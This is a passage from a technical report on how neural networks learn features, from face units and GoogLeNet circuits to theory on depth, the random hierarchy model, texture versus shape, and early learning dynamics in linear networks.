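To look for a face unit, the researchers ran 37,000 test images through the network, 13,026 of faces and the rest of other objects. For each unit, they tried 20 thresholds, counted an image as a face if the unit's activation exceeded the threshold, and recorded the unit's best accuracy. They then compared the best unit with several alternatives.

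| Method | Accuracy on faces |
|---|---|
| Always answering "no face" | 64.8% |
| Best unit in the same network with random weights | 67.0% |
| Best unit in a one-layer network | 71.0% |
| Best unit after removing images with faces from training | 72.5% |
| Best of 100,000 training patches used directly as filters | 74.0% |
| Best unit in a network without contrast normalisation | 78.5% |
| Best unit in the full network | 81.7% |

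Always answering "no face" scores 64.8%, which makes the best unit's 81.7% less impressive than it sounds. The unit gets about 6,800 of the 37,000 images wrong, roughly half the 13,026 errors made by always answering "no face". Choosing the unit and its threshold on the test images also inflates the score a little. Picking the best unit in the same way from the network with random weights gained only about two percentage points, so this effect is small.

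Removing the images with faces from training eliminated more than half of the network's advantage over always answering "no face", and left it slightly worse than a well-chosen patch at detecting faces. Even with a billion parameters and nine layers, the network did not become a good face detector without faces to learn from. The automatic detector used to find the images to remove probably missed some faces, so the true effect may be larger.

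The evidence on depth is mixed. The full network did much better than one layer, but units in a one-layer network also have much smaller receptive fields, with filters only 18 pixels wide. Le and colleagues also trained autoencoders of a more ordinary design, in which the best unit's face-detection accuracy was 72.3% with three layers and 70.9% with six. Varying the number of channels in their own network changed accuracy only slightly. The arrangement of the layers, particularly the pooling and contrast normalisation, seems to have mattered more than the number of layers.

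Le and colleagues made pictures of the best unit in two ways. They collected the 48 test images that produced the strongest responses, and they used activation maximisation with the length of the image fixed at 1. The first method gave photographs of faces and the second a blurry face. This agreement is reassuring, especially since fixing an image's length does not favour any particular shape. But both methods show only the unit's strongest responses, so they don't show the thousands of images it misclassified.

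The researchers also shifted, enlarged and rotated a few faces, and the unit kept responding over a range of changes. Other units detected cat faces and human bodies with about 75% and 77% accuracy. None of these tests involved telling people apart. The unit detected faces without identifying anyone, so in this report's terms it had learned a complex feature without making a fine distinction.

### Training to tell people apart

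Identifying faces requires fine distinctions. John and colleagues visualised VGG-Face, a network trained on photographs labelled with each person's identity. It has the same 13 convolutional layers as the 16-layer VGG, whose standard design has about 134 million parameters before the output layer. The output layer adds 4,097 parameters for each person in the training set.

John and colleagues used activation maximisation with a penalty on the size of the image. The table lists their description alongside the receptive fields for VGG's usual 224×224-pixel images.

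| Part of the network | What the pictures show | Receptive field (pixels across) |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layers 1 to 6 | Simple patterns | 3 to 32 |
| Convolutional layers 7 to 9 | More complex patterns | 40 to 76 |
| Convolutional layers 10 to 13 | Facial features and parts of the face | 92 to 196 |
| Output units | Individual people's faces | Whole picture |

The layer boundaries in the table are approximate. They come from John and colleagues' caption, but the main text of their paper places eyes and noses in the middle levels and parts of the face in the fully connected layers. John and colleagues also review a 2019 study by Zhong and Deng, who used Zeiler and Fergus's projection method on face networks and found a similar hierarchy, so the order does not depend on activation maximisation.

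The pictures of output units follow almost directly from the labels. Training raises each output unit's response to one person and lowers it for everyone else, so its picture ought to look something like that person. The eyes and noses in the hidden layers are more informative, because the network was given no labels for them. The size penalty contains no information about faces, so it did not produce them either.

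In the last convolutional layer, different units responded most strongly to different shapes of eyes and noses. John and colleagues suggest that each shape probably represents a different identity. A safer claim is that the shapes help to separate identities, since many people have similar noses and one unit can respond to all of them.

They compared these pictures with ones from a second 16-layer VGG network, trained to estimate which way a head is facing. Its late units also responded to facial parts, but these varied in pose and little in shape. For example, the same kind of nose appeared from different angles. This makes sense, because the shape of a nose is much more useful for identifying someone than for estimating which way they are facing.

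This is the most useful comparison among the older pictures because the two networks have the same number of layers and almost the same number of parameters. Near the output, both networks respond to complex things, but they draw different fine distinctions. Size cannot explain this difference, so it must come from the training task and the photographs used for it. However, the comparison rests on a sample of pictures, and John and colleagues did not count how many units in each network varied in shape or in pose.

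### A face unit without a face label

Yosinski and colleagues found a face unit in a network nearly identical to AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner. The network had been trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. None of the classes was "face", although many of the photographs included people.

The unit was channel 151 of the fifth and last convolutional layer, which has 256 channels, each a 13×13 grid. Yosinski and colleagues noticed it with a program that displays every channel's response to a live webcam. When someone moved in front of the camera, the bright spot in the channel's grid moved with their face. The spot persisted when the face's size, pose, lighting or background changed. The nine training images with the strongest responses all showed human faces, but the channel also responded to a cat's face and to photographs of lions.

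In the live test, the researchers could change one thing at a time and watch the response, which an optimised picture doesn't allow. The test also showed that the unit responded to more than humans, although the top-activating images had suggested otherwise. Yosinski and colleagues found units for text, flowers, fruit and shoulders in the same way. They argue that the network learned to detect such things because they help it identify the classes that did have labels.

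The four networks can now be put side by side.

| Network | Parameters | Training images | Labels | Face-related result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep belief network (2009) | 287,000 | Natural scenes, then up to 100 faces | None | Facial parts, then whole faces |
| Video-frame autoencoder (2012) | 1 billion | 10 million video frames | None | A unit that detects faces |
| VGG-Face | 134 million plus the output layer | Photographs of faces | The person's identity | Facial parts of different shapes, then individuals |
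| AlexNet-like classifier (2015) | 60 million | 1.3 million photographs | 1,000 classes, none for faces | A unit that detects human and animal faces |

The table doesn't show that more parameters bring finer features. The network with a billion parameters has a unit for faces in general, while VGG-Face, with about a seventh as many, separates individuals. The smallest network has the neatest progression, probably because it had little else to learn. The table doesn't rule out a benefit from size either, because the networks differ in many other ways.

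### Face recognisers in 2025 and 2026

Current face recognisers usually turn a photograph into a template, typically a list of 512 numbers, and compare two templates by the cosine of the angle between them. If the cosine is above a threshold, the system treats the photographs as showing the same person. This works even for people who were not in the training set. Each identity corresponds to a direction in the 512-dimensional space, so these networks have no output unit for each person that feature visualisation could picture.

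Many of these systems are smaller than VGG-Face. Two widely used convolutional recognisers, iResNet-50 and iResNet-100, have about 44 million and 65 million parameters, counted by adding up the layers of the standard designs. Swin-Tiny, a transformer that first exchanges information within small windows of the image, has about 28 million.

*LVFace* (You, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of vision transformers trained for face recognition. It reports their size as computation per photograph, which is 11.4 billion operations for the Base model and 25.3 billion for Large. The parameter counts can be estimated from the layout such models commonly use, in which Base has 24 layers of width 512. A transformer layer of width D has about 12D² weights, so the layers hold 24 × 12 × 512² ≈ 75 million. Merging the 144 patches into one template takes about 38 million more, for roughly 114 million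 in total. The same calculation gives well over 200 million for Large, whose layers are 768 wide.

Their results show how much extra size helps with the fine distinction. In the test below, the threshold was set so that the system wrongly matched one in 100,000 pairs of photographs of different people. The score is the share of same-person pairs it matched at that threshold.

| Model | Training images | Same-person pairs matched |
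|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 17 million | 95.63% |
| Small | 17 million | 96.52% |
| Base | 17 million | 97.00% |
| Large | 17 million | 97.02% |
| Large | 42.5 million | 97.25% |

The share of missed pairs fell by almost a third between the Tiny and Base models, from 4.37% to 3.00%. Moving up to Large made almost no difference until the researchers also used a larger dataset, with 2 million people instead of 360,000. The training method mattered too. For vision transformers trained with an earlier method, You and colleagues list an accuracy of 95.24% for Small and 94.08% for Base, so a larger model could do worse. These accuracy figures don't show which features the larger models gained.

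Researchers have only recently begun to make pictures of such features. *FaceMINT* (Rot, Jutreša and colleagues, 2025) introduced a software library that applies activation maximisation to any neuron, channel or layer of a face recogniser. The library can also search a dataset for top-activating images and train sparse autoencoders on a layer's activity. Rot and colleagues applied it to AdaFace, a convolutional recogniser, and SwinFace, a transformer. Recognisers expect aligned photographs, with the eyes and mouth in roughly fixed places, and the paper notes that activation maximisation can use these positions to guide its search. Doing so makes the pictures easier to read, but a face-like layout may then come from the method rather than the network.

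In *SCOUT*, Todorov, Rot and colleagues (2026) studied four recognisers: iResNet-50, iResNet-100, Swin-Tiny and a ViT-Base. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the templates of about 17 million photographs. The autoencoder represents each template with about 32 active features from a dictionary of 8,192, and each feature has its own direction in template space.

To find a feature for baldness, for example, they used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a text. CLIP selected the 1,024 photographs that best matched phrases such as "bald person" and the 1,024 that matched worst. Each feature's selectivity was

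S = (share of matching faces on which it is active) − (share of non-matching faces on which it is active)

A feature that is active on 90% of the first group and 5% of the second would score 0.85. Todorov and colleagues took the ten highest-scoring features and looked at the 10,000 faces that activated each one most strongly, counting each person once. They kept a feature only if CLIP judged at least 80% of these faces to match the description. This check is much more demanding than looking at a few top-activating images.

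They then changed the templates and observed the result. If x is a template and d a feature's direction, both of length 1, the edited template is

x′ = (x + αd) / ‖x + αd‖

where α sets the strength of the change. If d is at right angles to x, an α of 0.4 leaves a cosine of 1/√1.16 ≈ 0.93 between the old and new templates. A separate network, the decoder, turned the edited templates back into pictures. At this strength, the people in the pictures looked balder with all four recognisers, and CLIP's baldness score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by between 0.28 and 0.53 on average. For iResNet-100, the researchers repeated the test on four other descriptions with two different decoders, and both changed the pictures in the intended direction.

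Convolutional networks and transformers therefore both learn directions that correspond to visible properties of a face, including some, like baldness, that are not a reliable guide to identity. The edits had little effect on recognition. The recognisers wrongly rejected between 0.20% and 0.33% of same-person pairs before the edits, and at most 0.73% even at α = 1. But this test used a lenient threshold that allowed one false match in 100 pairs, whereas You and colleagues allowed one in 100,000.

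Every top-activating image in this study came from a dataset of faces, and the decoders had learned to draw faces, so every picture would show a whole face whatever the feature responded to. The evidence about the feature is in what the faces have in common, or in what changes as α increases. The dictionary is also incomplete. The cosine between a template and its reconstruction averaged between 0.77 and 0.83, so the active features account for only about 60% to 70% of the template's squared length. Some of what distinguishes one person from another may be in the remainder. Todorov and colleagues examined only the final templates, so their work does not test whether current recognisers still progress from edges to parts to faces.

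*FAME* (2026) maps which region of a photograph is responsible for the response at each position in a feature map, using three convolutional recognisers with 18, 50 and 101 layers. Such maps locate the source of a response but don't identify which property of an eye or a mouth produced it, so they can't be used to determine whether the 101-layer network responds to finer differences than the 18-layer one.

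A recogniser may not need features for whole faces. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (2025) describes a system that compares two photographs patch by patch and adds up the similarity scores. With patches of 28×28 pixels from 112×112-pixel photographs, each covering a sixteenth of the picture, it was competitive with other systems, and with 56×56 patches it surpassed the best existing methods. The sum still draws on many parts of the face, but no score depends on how distant parts fit together. Detailed comparisons of small regions can apparently replace much of what whole-face units do in the familiar figure, at least for deciding whether two photographs show the same person.

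## Why do deeper layers respond to more complex things?

In networks as different as a small deep belief network and VGG-Face, earlier layers respond to simple patterns, and later ones respond to parts of faces and then whole faces. One explanation that fits both is that a later unit can respond to a combination of things that earlier units respond to separately. Pictures of single units can't confirm this because they don't show how one unit depends on another. The weights between units do show that dependence, and researchers have studied them most closely in GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1.

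### The sequence in GoogLeNet

*Feature Visualization* sorts its pictures of GoogLeNet's units into five kinds. Most layer names begin with "mixed" because those layers apply filters of several sizes side by side. The table adds receptive fields, calculated with the earlier formula using the widest filter in each layer.

| What the pictures show | Layer | Receptive field (pixels across) |
|---|---|---|
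| Edges | conv2d0, the first layer | 7 |
| Textures | mixed3a | 59 |
| Patterns | mixed4a | 171 |
| Parts | mixed4b and mixed4c | 235 and 299 |
| Objects | mixed4d and mixed4e | 363 and 427 |

GoogLeNet takes pictures 224 pixels wide, so the units for parts and objects can in principle respond to anything in the picture.

The five labels describe selected examples, and the real boundaries between them are blurred. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, a 2020 article that the newsletter Dynamically Typed quotes, covers the network's first five layers, which end just before the "patterns" row in the table. Starting from raw pixels, these layers detect boundaries, then curves, circles, spirals and triangles, and then eyes and, crudely, very small heads. A unit in the fifth layer has a receptive field 91 pixels wide, which is enough for a small head. How early a network can detect an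 object therefore depends on the object's size in the picture as well as its complexity.

### Reading a circuit from its weights

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced how GoogLeNet's features depend on one another. In the paper, a "circuit" is a group of features and the weights that connect them. In a convolutional layer, the connection from one channel to another is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. A positive weight makes the later unit respond more strongly when the earlier feature appears at that position, and a negative weight makes it respond less strongly.

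One channel in mixed4c detects cars by combining channels in the previous layer that detect car windows, car bodies and wheels. Windows raise its response at the top of its 5×5 grid and lower it at the bottom. Wheels do the opposite, and car bodies raise the response mainly near the bottom. Adjacent positions in these layers are 16 pixels apart, so the grid relates things up to 64 pixels apart vertically or horizontally.

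A simplified version with made-up numbers shows how the unit can respond to how parts are arranged, rather than just to which parts are present. The window channel has a weight of +1 at the top and −1 at the bottom, the wheel channel has the reverse, and the bias is −1.5. With a window at the top and a wheel at the bottom, the sum is 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 and the unit responds. With only the window at the top, the sum is −0.5, and with the wheel above the window, it is −3.5. ReLU turns both into 0. The unit computes the same kind of weighted sum as a first-layer edge filter, and it detects something more complex only because its inputs are more complex.

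A longer circuit, spanning four layers, detects dogs' heads. ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, so it isn't surprising that GoogLeNet has many units for them. For three layers, the network has separate units for heads that face left and heads that face right, and the two sets inhibit each other. Units in the next layer take input from both sets and respond whichever way the dog is facing. Some units along the way respond to a head joined to a neck, and they have positive weights for a head only on the correct side of the neck. As Olah and colleagues point out, the network could have used a much cruder method, responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. They also found more direct connections that bypass the left and right units, so the network may use both methods.

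The most thorough test used curve detectors in mixed3b, which respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each one has positive weights for simpler curve detectors of similar orientation, and these weights are arranged along a curve. Simpler detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights. Olah and colleagues set all the weights by hand to follow this pattern, and the resulting units behaved much like the originals. This shows that combining simpler features is enough to produce the more complex one, which could not be established from a picture of a curve detector.

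Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in AlexNet, a 19-layer VGG and a 50-layer ResNet, but they call their evidence that different networks learn the same features anecdotal. They also chose which circuits to present, and they don't understand the role of many small weights even in the curve detectors. The grids they show for some connections are approximations that combine two steps into one and leave out a ReLU between them. Features don't always become purer with depth. In the layer after the car detector, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs.

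### The same order in vision transformers

Early units in a convolutional network cover too little of the picture to respond to a large object, so some progression from simple to complex features is inevitable. Vision transformers don't have this limit, so we can use them to test whether narrow receptive fields fully explain the progression.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports on sparse autoencoders trained on the layers of three transformers. The first transformer learned from labelled photographs, the second, CLIP, from pictures with captions, and the third, DINOv2, without labels. The researchers described 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in total. In the transformer trained on labels, features for colours and lines were common in early layers, and features for parts of objects and whole objects became more common in later layers.

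Although the network could combine information from the whole picture at once, its first features mostly describe single patches. One feature in the first layer responds to an L-shaped corner only if the corner lines up with the grid of patches, and not if it is split between them. The second layer has curve detectors, each for a particular angle, which together cover all angles, as GoogLeNet's do. A feature several layers later responds to the foreheads of many different animals.

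The researchers also tested whether later features depend on earlier ones. They started from the features that contributed most to the score for a class and worked backwards, selecting the features in each previous layer that most affected those already selected. They then set the selected features in one layer to their typical values and measured how much the activity of the selected features in later layers fell. Averaged over circuits of different sizes, the drop was about 54% in all three transformers, compared with 31% to 36% for randomly chosen features. This evidence is broader than that in *Zoom In* because it comes from 1,500 random photographs rather than a few chosen circuits.

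Raters found features in the middle layers harder to interpret than those in early and late layers. Some of these features don't fit the familiar sequence of edges, parts and objects, because they are more complex than edges but aren't parts of objects. They responded to the narrow space between two objects, or to vanishing points, where parallel lines appear to meet.

Since transformers show much the same order, narrow receptive fields can't be a complete explanation. A more likely explanation is that a single layer can do only a limited amount of computation, so it takes several to get from detecting patches of colour to detecting an animal's forehead. The two explanations overlap, however, because transformers also learn to exchange information over longer distances in later layers.

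### Why combining features saves units

A network with only one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if it has enough units, so in principle it could detect cars directly from pixels. The advantage of depth is that it can need far fewer units. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, gives an example simple enough to check by hand. The input is a single number x between 0 and 1, and the network starts by computing

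f(x) = 2x if x ≤ ½, and 2(1 − x) if x > ½

The graph of f looks like a tent, rising from 0 to 1 and falling back to 0. Two ReLU units are enough to compute f, because f(x) = 2 × ReLU(x) − 4 × ReLU(x − ½).

The next layer applies the same function to the first layer's output. Starting from 0.1, the first layer gives 0.2 and the second gives 0.4. Starting from 0.4, they give 0.8 and then 0.4 again. The inputs 0.6 and 0.9 also end up at 0.4. Four inputs give the same output because the graph now has two tents side by side, made of four straight pieces. Each layer folds the line in half, so that x and 1 − x become the same number and later layers treat both halves the same way. The number of pieces therefore doubles with each layer, and ten layers of two units produce a zigzag of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pieces.

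A single hidden layer can only add up the outputs of its units, and each ReLU unit bends the graph at one point. A zigzag of 1,024 pieces has 1,023 bends, so it needs at least 1,023 units. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (Arora, Basu and colleagues, 2016) proves this bound for any such graph. It also shows that k hidden layers of w units each can produce wᵏ pieces, so several combinations of depth and width can draw the same zigzag. The parameter counts in the table include all weights and biases.

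| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Total units | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 3,073 |
| 2 | 32 | 64 | 1,153 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 93 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 61 |

The second hidden layer accounts for most of the saving in units, and going from five layers to ten saves none. Depth helps more as the number of pieces grows, but this example gives no reason to expect each extra layer to help as much as the last. Eldan and Shamir likewise found, in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2015), that for some functions of many inputs, a network with one hidden layer needs exponentially more units than a network with two.

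A shallow network can need far more units than a deep one even if it is allowed some mistakes. Telgarsky placed 2ᵏ points along a line and labelled them alternately 0 and 1. A network with 2k layers of two units each can label every point correctly. A network with a small fixed number of layers will get at least a sixth of the points wrong unless its number of units grows exponentially with k.

The dog-head circuit benefits from something similar to folding, although recognising a dog is not much like drawing a zigzag. Once the network has units that respond to heads facing either way, later layers can use these units instead of dealing with each direction separately. A network with one hidden layer can't do this because it has no intermediate result to reuse.

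All this concerns what a network can represent, and doesn't show that training will find the compact solution. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the result "an approximation lower bound, not an optimization theorem". Practical tasks also may not have the structure that makes depth so efficient.

### Learning a hierarchy from examples

Studying what networks learn is easier if the structure of the data is known exactly. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, introduced artificial data with a built-in hierarchy, which they call the random hierarchy model. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a thesis by one of its inventors, illustrates the idea with a photograph of a snow leopard, which one can break down into features, then into smaller features, and so on. The model creates an artificial "picture" as follows:

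1. Choose one of n_c classes.
2. Replace the class with a group of s high-level features. Each class has m possible groups, and one of them is chosen at random.
3. Replace each of these features with a group of s lower-level features, again one of m possibilities.
4. Continue until there have been L rounds of replacement. The features at the bottom are the network's input.

The m groups that can replace the same feature are called synonyms, because swapping one for another never changes the class. No group can stand for two different features, so every input has exactly one correct class. Cagnetta and colleagues choose the replacement rules at random and keep them fixed. The network receives only the inputs and their classes, so it has to learn from these which groups are synonyms.

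Take 10 classes, m = 4, L = 3 and groups of two. Each input then has d = 2³ = 8 features. Creating it requires one choice in the first round, two in the second and four in the third, which makes seven choices with four options each. Each class therefore has 4⁷ = 16,384 possible inputs, and the ten classes together have 163,840. The general formula is

number of possible inputs = n_c × m^((d − 1)/(s − 1))

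The level below the classes must have at least seven different features, because ten classes with four pairs each need 40 different pairs, and six features can form only 36.

Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks with L + 1 layers on data of this kind. They counted the task as learned when the error on new inputs was less than a tenth of what random guessing would give, which would be 9% in this example. The number of training examples required was about

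P* ≈ n_c × m^L

In the example, that is 10 × 4³ = 640, or 0.4% of all possible inputs. The formula is most accurate for large m, so 640 is only a rough estimate. Fully connected networks with a single hidden layer needed far more examples. The number grew in proportion to the number of possible inputs, and the networks learned the task only after training on a large share of those inputs.

### Where the number of examples comes from

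The formula for P* follows from comparing signal and noise. Suppose that each level in the example has eight features. At the bottom, each of the eight features from the level above can become one of four pairs, so there are 32 possible pairs. For a given class and position, three successive choices determine which pair appears. Each choice has four options, so there are 4³ = 64 ways to make them. On average, two of these ways lead to each pair, but because the rules are random, more lead to some pairs and fewer to others. The typical variation is about 1/√2, or 71%, of the average.

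This variation is the signal. A pair that is unusually common in some class gives a clue to the class, and synonyms give exactly the same clue because they stand for the same feature. A network can therefore identify synonyms by how often they occur in each class. In a limited training set, though, these frequencies are also subject to chance. With P examples, a given pair appears at a given position in a given class about P/(10 × 32) times, and the typical error in its frequency is one over the square root of that number. With 64 examples the error is about 224%, which drowns out the signal. With 640 it is 71%, the same size as the signal. In general, the two are equal when

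P/(n_c × m × v) = m^L/(m × v)

where v is the number of features per level. It appears on both sides and cancels, leaving P = n_c × m^L.

### How the layers group equivalent parts

To find out what each layer had learned, Cagnetta and colleagues replaced groups of features in the input with synonyms and measured how much the layer's activity changed. They divided this change by the typical difference in activity between two unrelated inputs. The result is 0 if the layer doesn't distinguish between synonyms and 1 if it responds to them as if they were unrelated.

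In a network trained on enough examples, the second and later layers hardly distinguished synonyms at the lowest level. The third and later layers also stopped distinguishing synonyms one level up, and the fourth and later layers did the same for synonyms two levels up. The first layer generally can't do this because a single weighted sum isn't enough to give the same response to several unrelated groups.

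This gives "more complex" a precise meaning. In the example with four synonyms, a feature just above the bottom level can take four different forms in the input. A feature one level higher can take 4 × 4² = 64 forms, and a class can take 16,384. A unit in a deeper layer can respond in nearly the same way to every form of its feature, so the network loses information about which form was present. That information doesn't matter for the classes the network was trained on, but it might matter for finer ones.

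Deeper layers learn higher levels of the hierarchy, but in these experiments every level became learnable at the same number of examples. The lowest level determines that number because its connection to the class label is the most indirect.

Depth alone was not enough. The researchers also trained deep networks in a "lazy" regime, in which the hidden layers barely change from their random starting values. The number of examples these networks needed grew exponentially with input length, even though their layers matched the hierarchy. Ordinary deep networks also failed when the researchers chose the rules so that no low-level group was more common in one class than in another. Some still did little better than guessing after training on over 90% of all possible inputs. Deep networks therefore learn hierarchies efficiently only if small parts of the input correlate with the label and training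 can change the hidden layers to use that correlation.

In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026), Ren, Dandi and colleagues prove that a deep convolutional network can learn this kind of data from roughly m^L examples. Their network has the same tree structure as the data, and they train it one layer at a time, whereas engineers usually train all layers together. The claim that shallow networks must do much worse is still unproved and rests on experiments and informal arguments.

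### Hierarchies without labels

Several members of the original group have since studied networks that learn without class labels. Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026), in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, compare two training methods. The first hides part of the input and trains the network to predict it. The network learns low-level features first, and each higher level takes about m times as many examples as the one below, so learning all the levels takes about v × m^(L+1) examples. The second trains the network to predict its own hidden responses to the missing part. Once the network has learned one level, it can predict features at that level instead of raw input. The next level is then no harder to learn than the first, and about v × m³ examples are enough however many levels there are.

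For a hierarchy with six levels, four synonyms, eight features per level and ten classes, the formulas give about 41,000 examples for training with labels, 131,000 for predicting the raw input and 512 for predicting hidden responses. These figures leave out constant factors, and the last two also leave out the labelled examples needed to learn the class names. Korchinski and colleagues tested the m³ rule with a clustering procedure and a neural network, and found exponents of 3.1 and 2.9. They also found evidence that data2vec, an existing method in which a network predicts its own responses, learns the levels in this way without any special design.

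It is uncertain how much of this applies to photographs. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated that a network should need between 1,000 and 30,000 examples to learn CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, which is consistent with results from real networks. But they had to guess the number of levels and synonyms, and the range is so wide that the match is weak evidence. The random hierarchy model also gives every part a fixed place and leaves nothing ambiguous, whereas in photographs parts can appear in different places or hide one another, and the same brown patch could be fur or bark.

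### Small patches can be enough

Networks that can't relate distant parts of a picture can still classify objects fairly well, which suggests that recognising an object doesn't require assembling it from parts. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, built such networks, called BagNets. A BagNet calculates a score for every class from each small patch of a picture, then averages the scores over all patches, so the order of the patches doesn't affect its answer. With patches 33 pixels wide, the correct class was among its five highest-scoring answers for 87.6% of ImageNet pictures, compared with about 93% for an ordinary 50-layer ResNet. With patches 17 pixels wide, it matched AlexNet.

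This is good evidence that a network can reach high accuracy on ImageNet without representing whole objects. It is weaker evidence about the role of depth, because BagNets are deep. Brendel and Bethge made them by replacing most of the 3×3 filters in a 50-layer ResNet with 1×1 filters, which narrows the receptive field but keeps the layers. A BagNet can still combine edges into an eye or a piece of fur, as long as the result fits into a patch 33 pixels wide. The patch-based face verification system described earlier is a similar case.

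At least some circuits in ordinary networks depend on how parts are arranged, such as those for left- and right-facing dog heads in GoogLeNet. So the BagNet result doesn't prove that ordinary networks ignore arrangement, even though Brendel and Bethge found that VGG and other standard networks resembled BagNets in which pictures they got wrong and in how they responded to changes in separate parts of a picture.

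### Removing layers from a residual network

A different challenge comes from networks that keep working after losing a layer. In a residual network, each block of layers computes a change and adds it to its input:

output = x + F(x)

If a residual block is deleted, its input x passes through unchanged. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, tested this on a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. Deleting almost any one of its 54 blocks barely affected accuracy, while deleting a layer from a VGG network reduced accuracy to chance. If every layer supplied the parts for the next, we would expect the residual network's accuracy to drop sharply too.

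Veit and colleagues explain the result by counting paths. Information can go through each block or around it, so 54 blocks create 2⁵⁴ paths from input to output. The average path goes through 27 blocks, and deleting one block leaves half of the paths intact. During training, most of the gradient comes from paths only 10 to 34 layers long. The network is therefore effectively shallower than its 110 layers, although these paths are still as deep as many ordinary networks.

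In *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2017) suggest another interpretation, in which successive blocks with the same grid size refine the same features instead of each creating a new level of features. Deleting one block then makes the features slightly less accurate but doesn't remove anything later blocks need. On this view, deeper layers can still respond to more complex things, but adding 50 layers to a network may improve its existing features without producing more complex ones.

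### Texture or shape?

Calling a unit an "object detector" also assumes that it responds to the object and not to something that usually accompanies it. *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2019) tested this with pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 96% of people's matched the shape, compared with only 22% of a 50-layer ResNet's.

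If networks mostly rely on texture, animal-like pictures of late units may give a misleading impression of how the networks recognise animals. But in the same study, Geirhos and colleagues found that the preference for texture depends on training. They repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer revealed the class. A ResNet of the same design trained on these pictures classified by shape rather than texture 81% of the time. A BagNet limited to 33-pixel patches, also trained on the repainted pictures, had the correct class among its first five answers about 49% of the time, compared with 79% for the ResNet. Convolutional networks can therefore learn to use larger shapes, and they benefit from doing so when texture doesn't help.

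Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) also dispute the original conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Not Biased Towards Texture*. They argue that a forced choice between conflicting cues shows which cue a network favours, but not how much it depends on each. They instead weakened shape, texture and colour separately and measured how much accuracy fell. By this measure, convolutional networks trained on ImageNet depend mainly on local shape, meaning the outlines of small parts, and less on texture. Newer designs and training methods reduced this dependence. Networks for medical images relied more on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture.

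The two studies measure different things, so both sets of results can be right. A network may depend heavily on small shapes and still classify a picture by texture when it shows the overall shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. Local shape would also explain why BagNets do so well, since an eye or the edge of an ear fits into a small patch.

Part of the disagreement is about words. Olah and colleagues note that people have no clear way to distinguish "a texture detector highly correlated with an object" from an object detector. A unit that responds to dog fur combines many edges and colours, so it is more complex than an edge detector, but it doesn't detect dogs. Most of the evidence for increasing complexity fits either kind of unit. To tell them apart, researchers have to vary texture and shape separately, or trace the weights back to see whether the unit responds only when the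 object's parts are in the right places.

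## Why would a network with more parameters draw finer distinctions?

Depth helps explain why later units respond to more complex things, because each layer can build on what earlier layers have detected. But a unit that combines edges into the shape of a gull doesn't necessarily distinguish two species of gull, and a network can gain parameters without gaining layers. To understand why size would lead to finer distinctions, we need to explain what a small network has to leave out. Theorists have proposed several explanations, though they developed most of them for simple mathematical models or for text.

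### Broad distinctions come before fine ones

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) calculates how learning proceeds in a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear function. The input names an item, such as a canary, and the network learns to list its properties. Without a nonlinear function, the hidden layer doesn't let the network represent anything new, but it changes how the network learns. Each of the network's two tables of weights changes at a rate that depends on the current values in the other, so learning starts slowly and then speeds up.

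One of their examples has four items and seven properties. Each item gets a 1 for every property it has and a 0 for every property it lacks.

| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all four | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Can move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Can fly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Can swim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

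Singular value decomposition splits such a table into independent patterns. Each pattern pairs a contrast between items with the properties that follow it, and has a strength s, called the singular value. To find the strength of "animal or plant", we assign +½ to each animal and −½ to each plant, add up these numbers along each row wherever the table has a 1, and square each total. The rows for moving and roots contribute 1 each, the four rows at the bottom contribute ¼ each, and the shared property contributes 0. These squares add up to 3, so s = √3. For "canary or salmon", with +0.71 for the canary and −0.71 for the salmon, only flying and swimming contribute, and s = 1.

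If a is the strength that a pattern has reached in the network so far, it grows according to

τ × da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ depends on the learning rate and the number of examples. If a starts at a small value ε, the time it takes to come within ε of its final value s is about

t = (τ/s) × ln(s/ε)

Without the hidden layer, the time is τ × ln(s/ε), which hardly depends on the strength. The table gives both times for τ = 1 and ε = 0.01.

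| Pattern | Strength | Time with a hidden layer | Time without |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | 2.65 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| Animal or plant | 1.73 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| Canary or salmon | 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Oak or rose | 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

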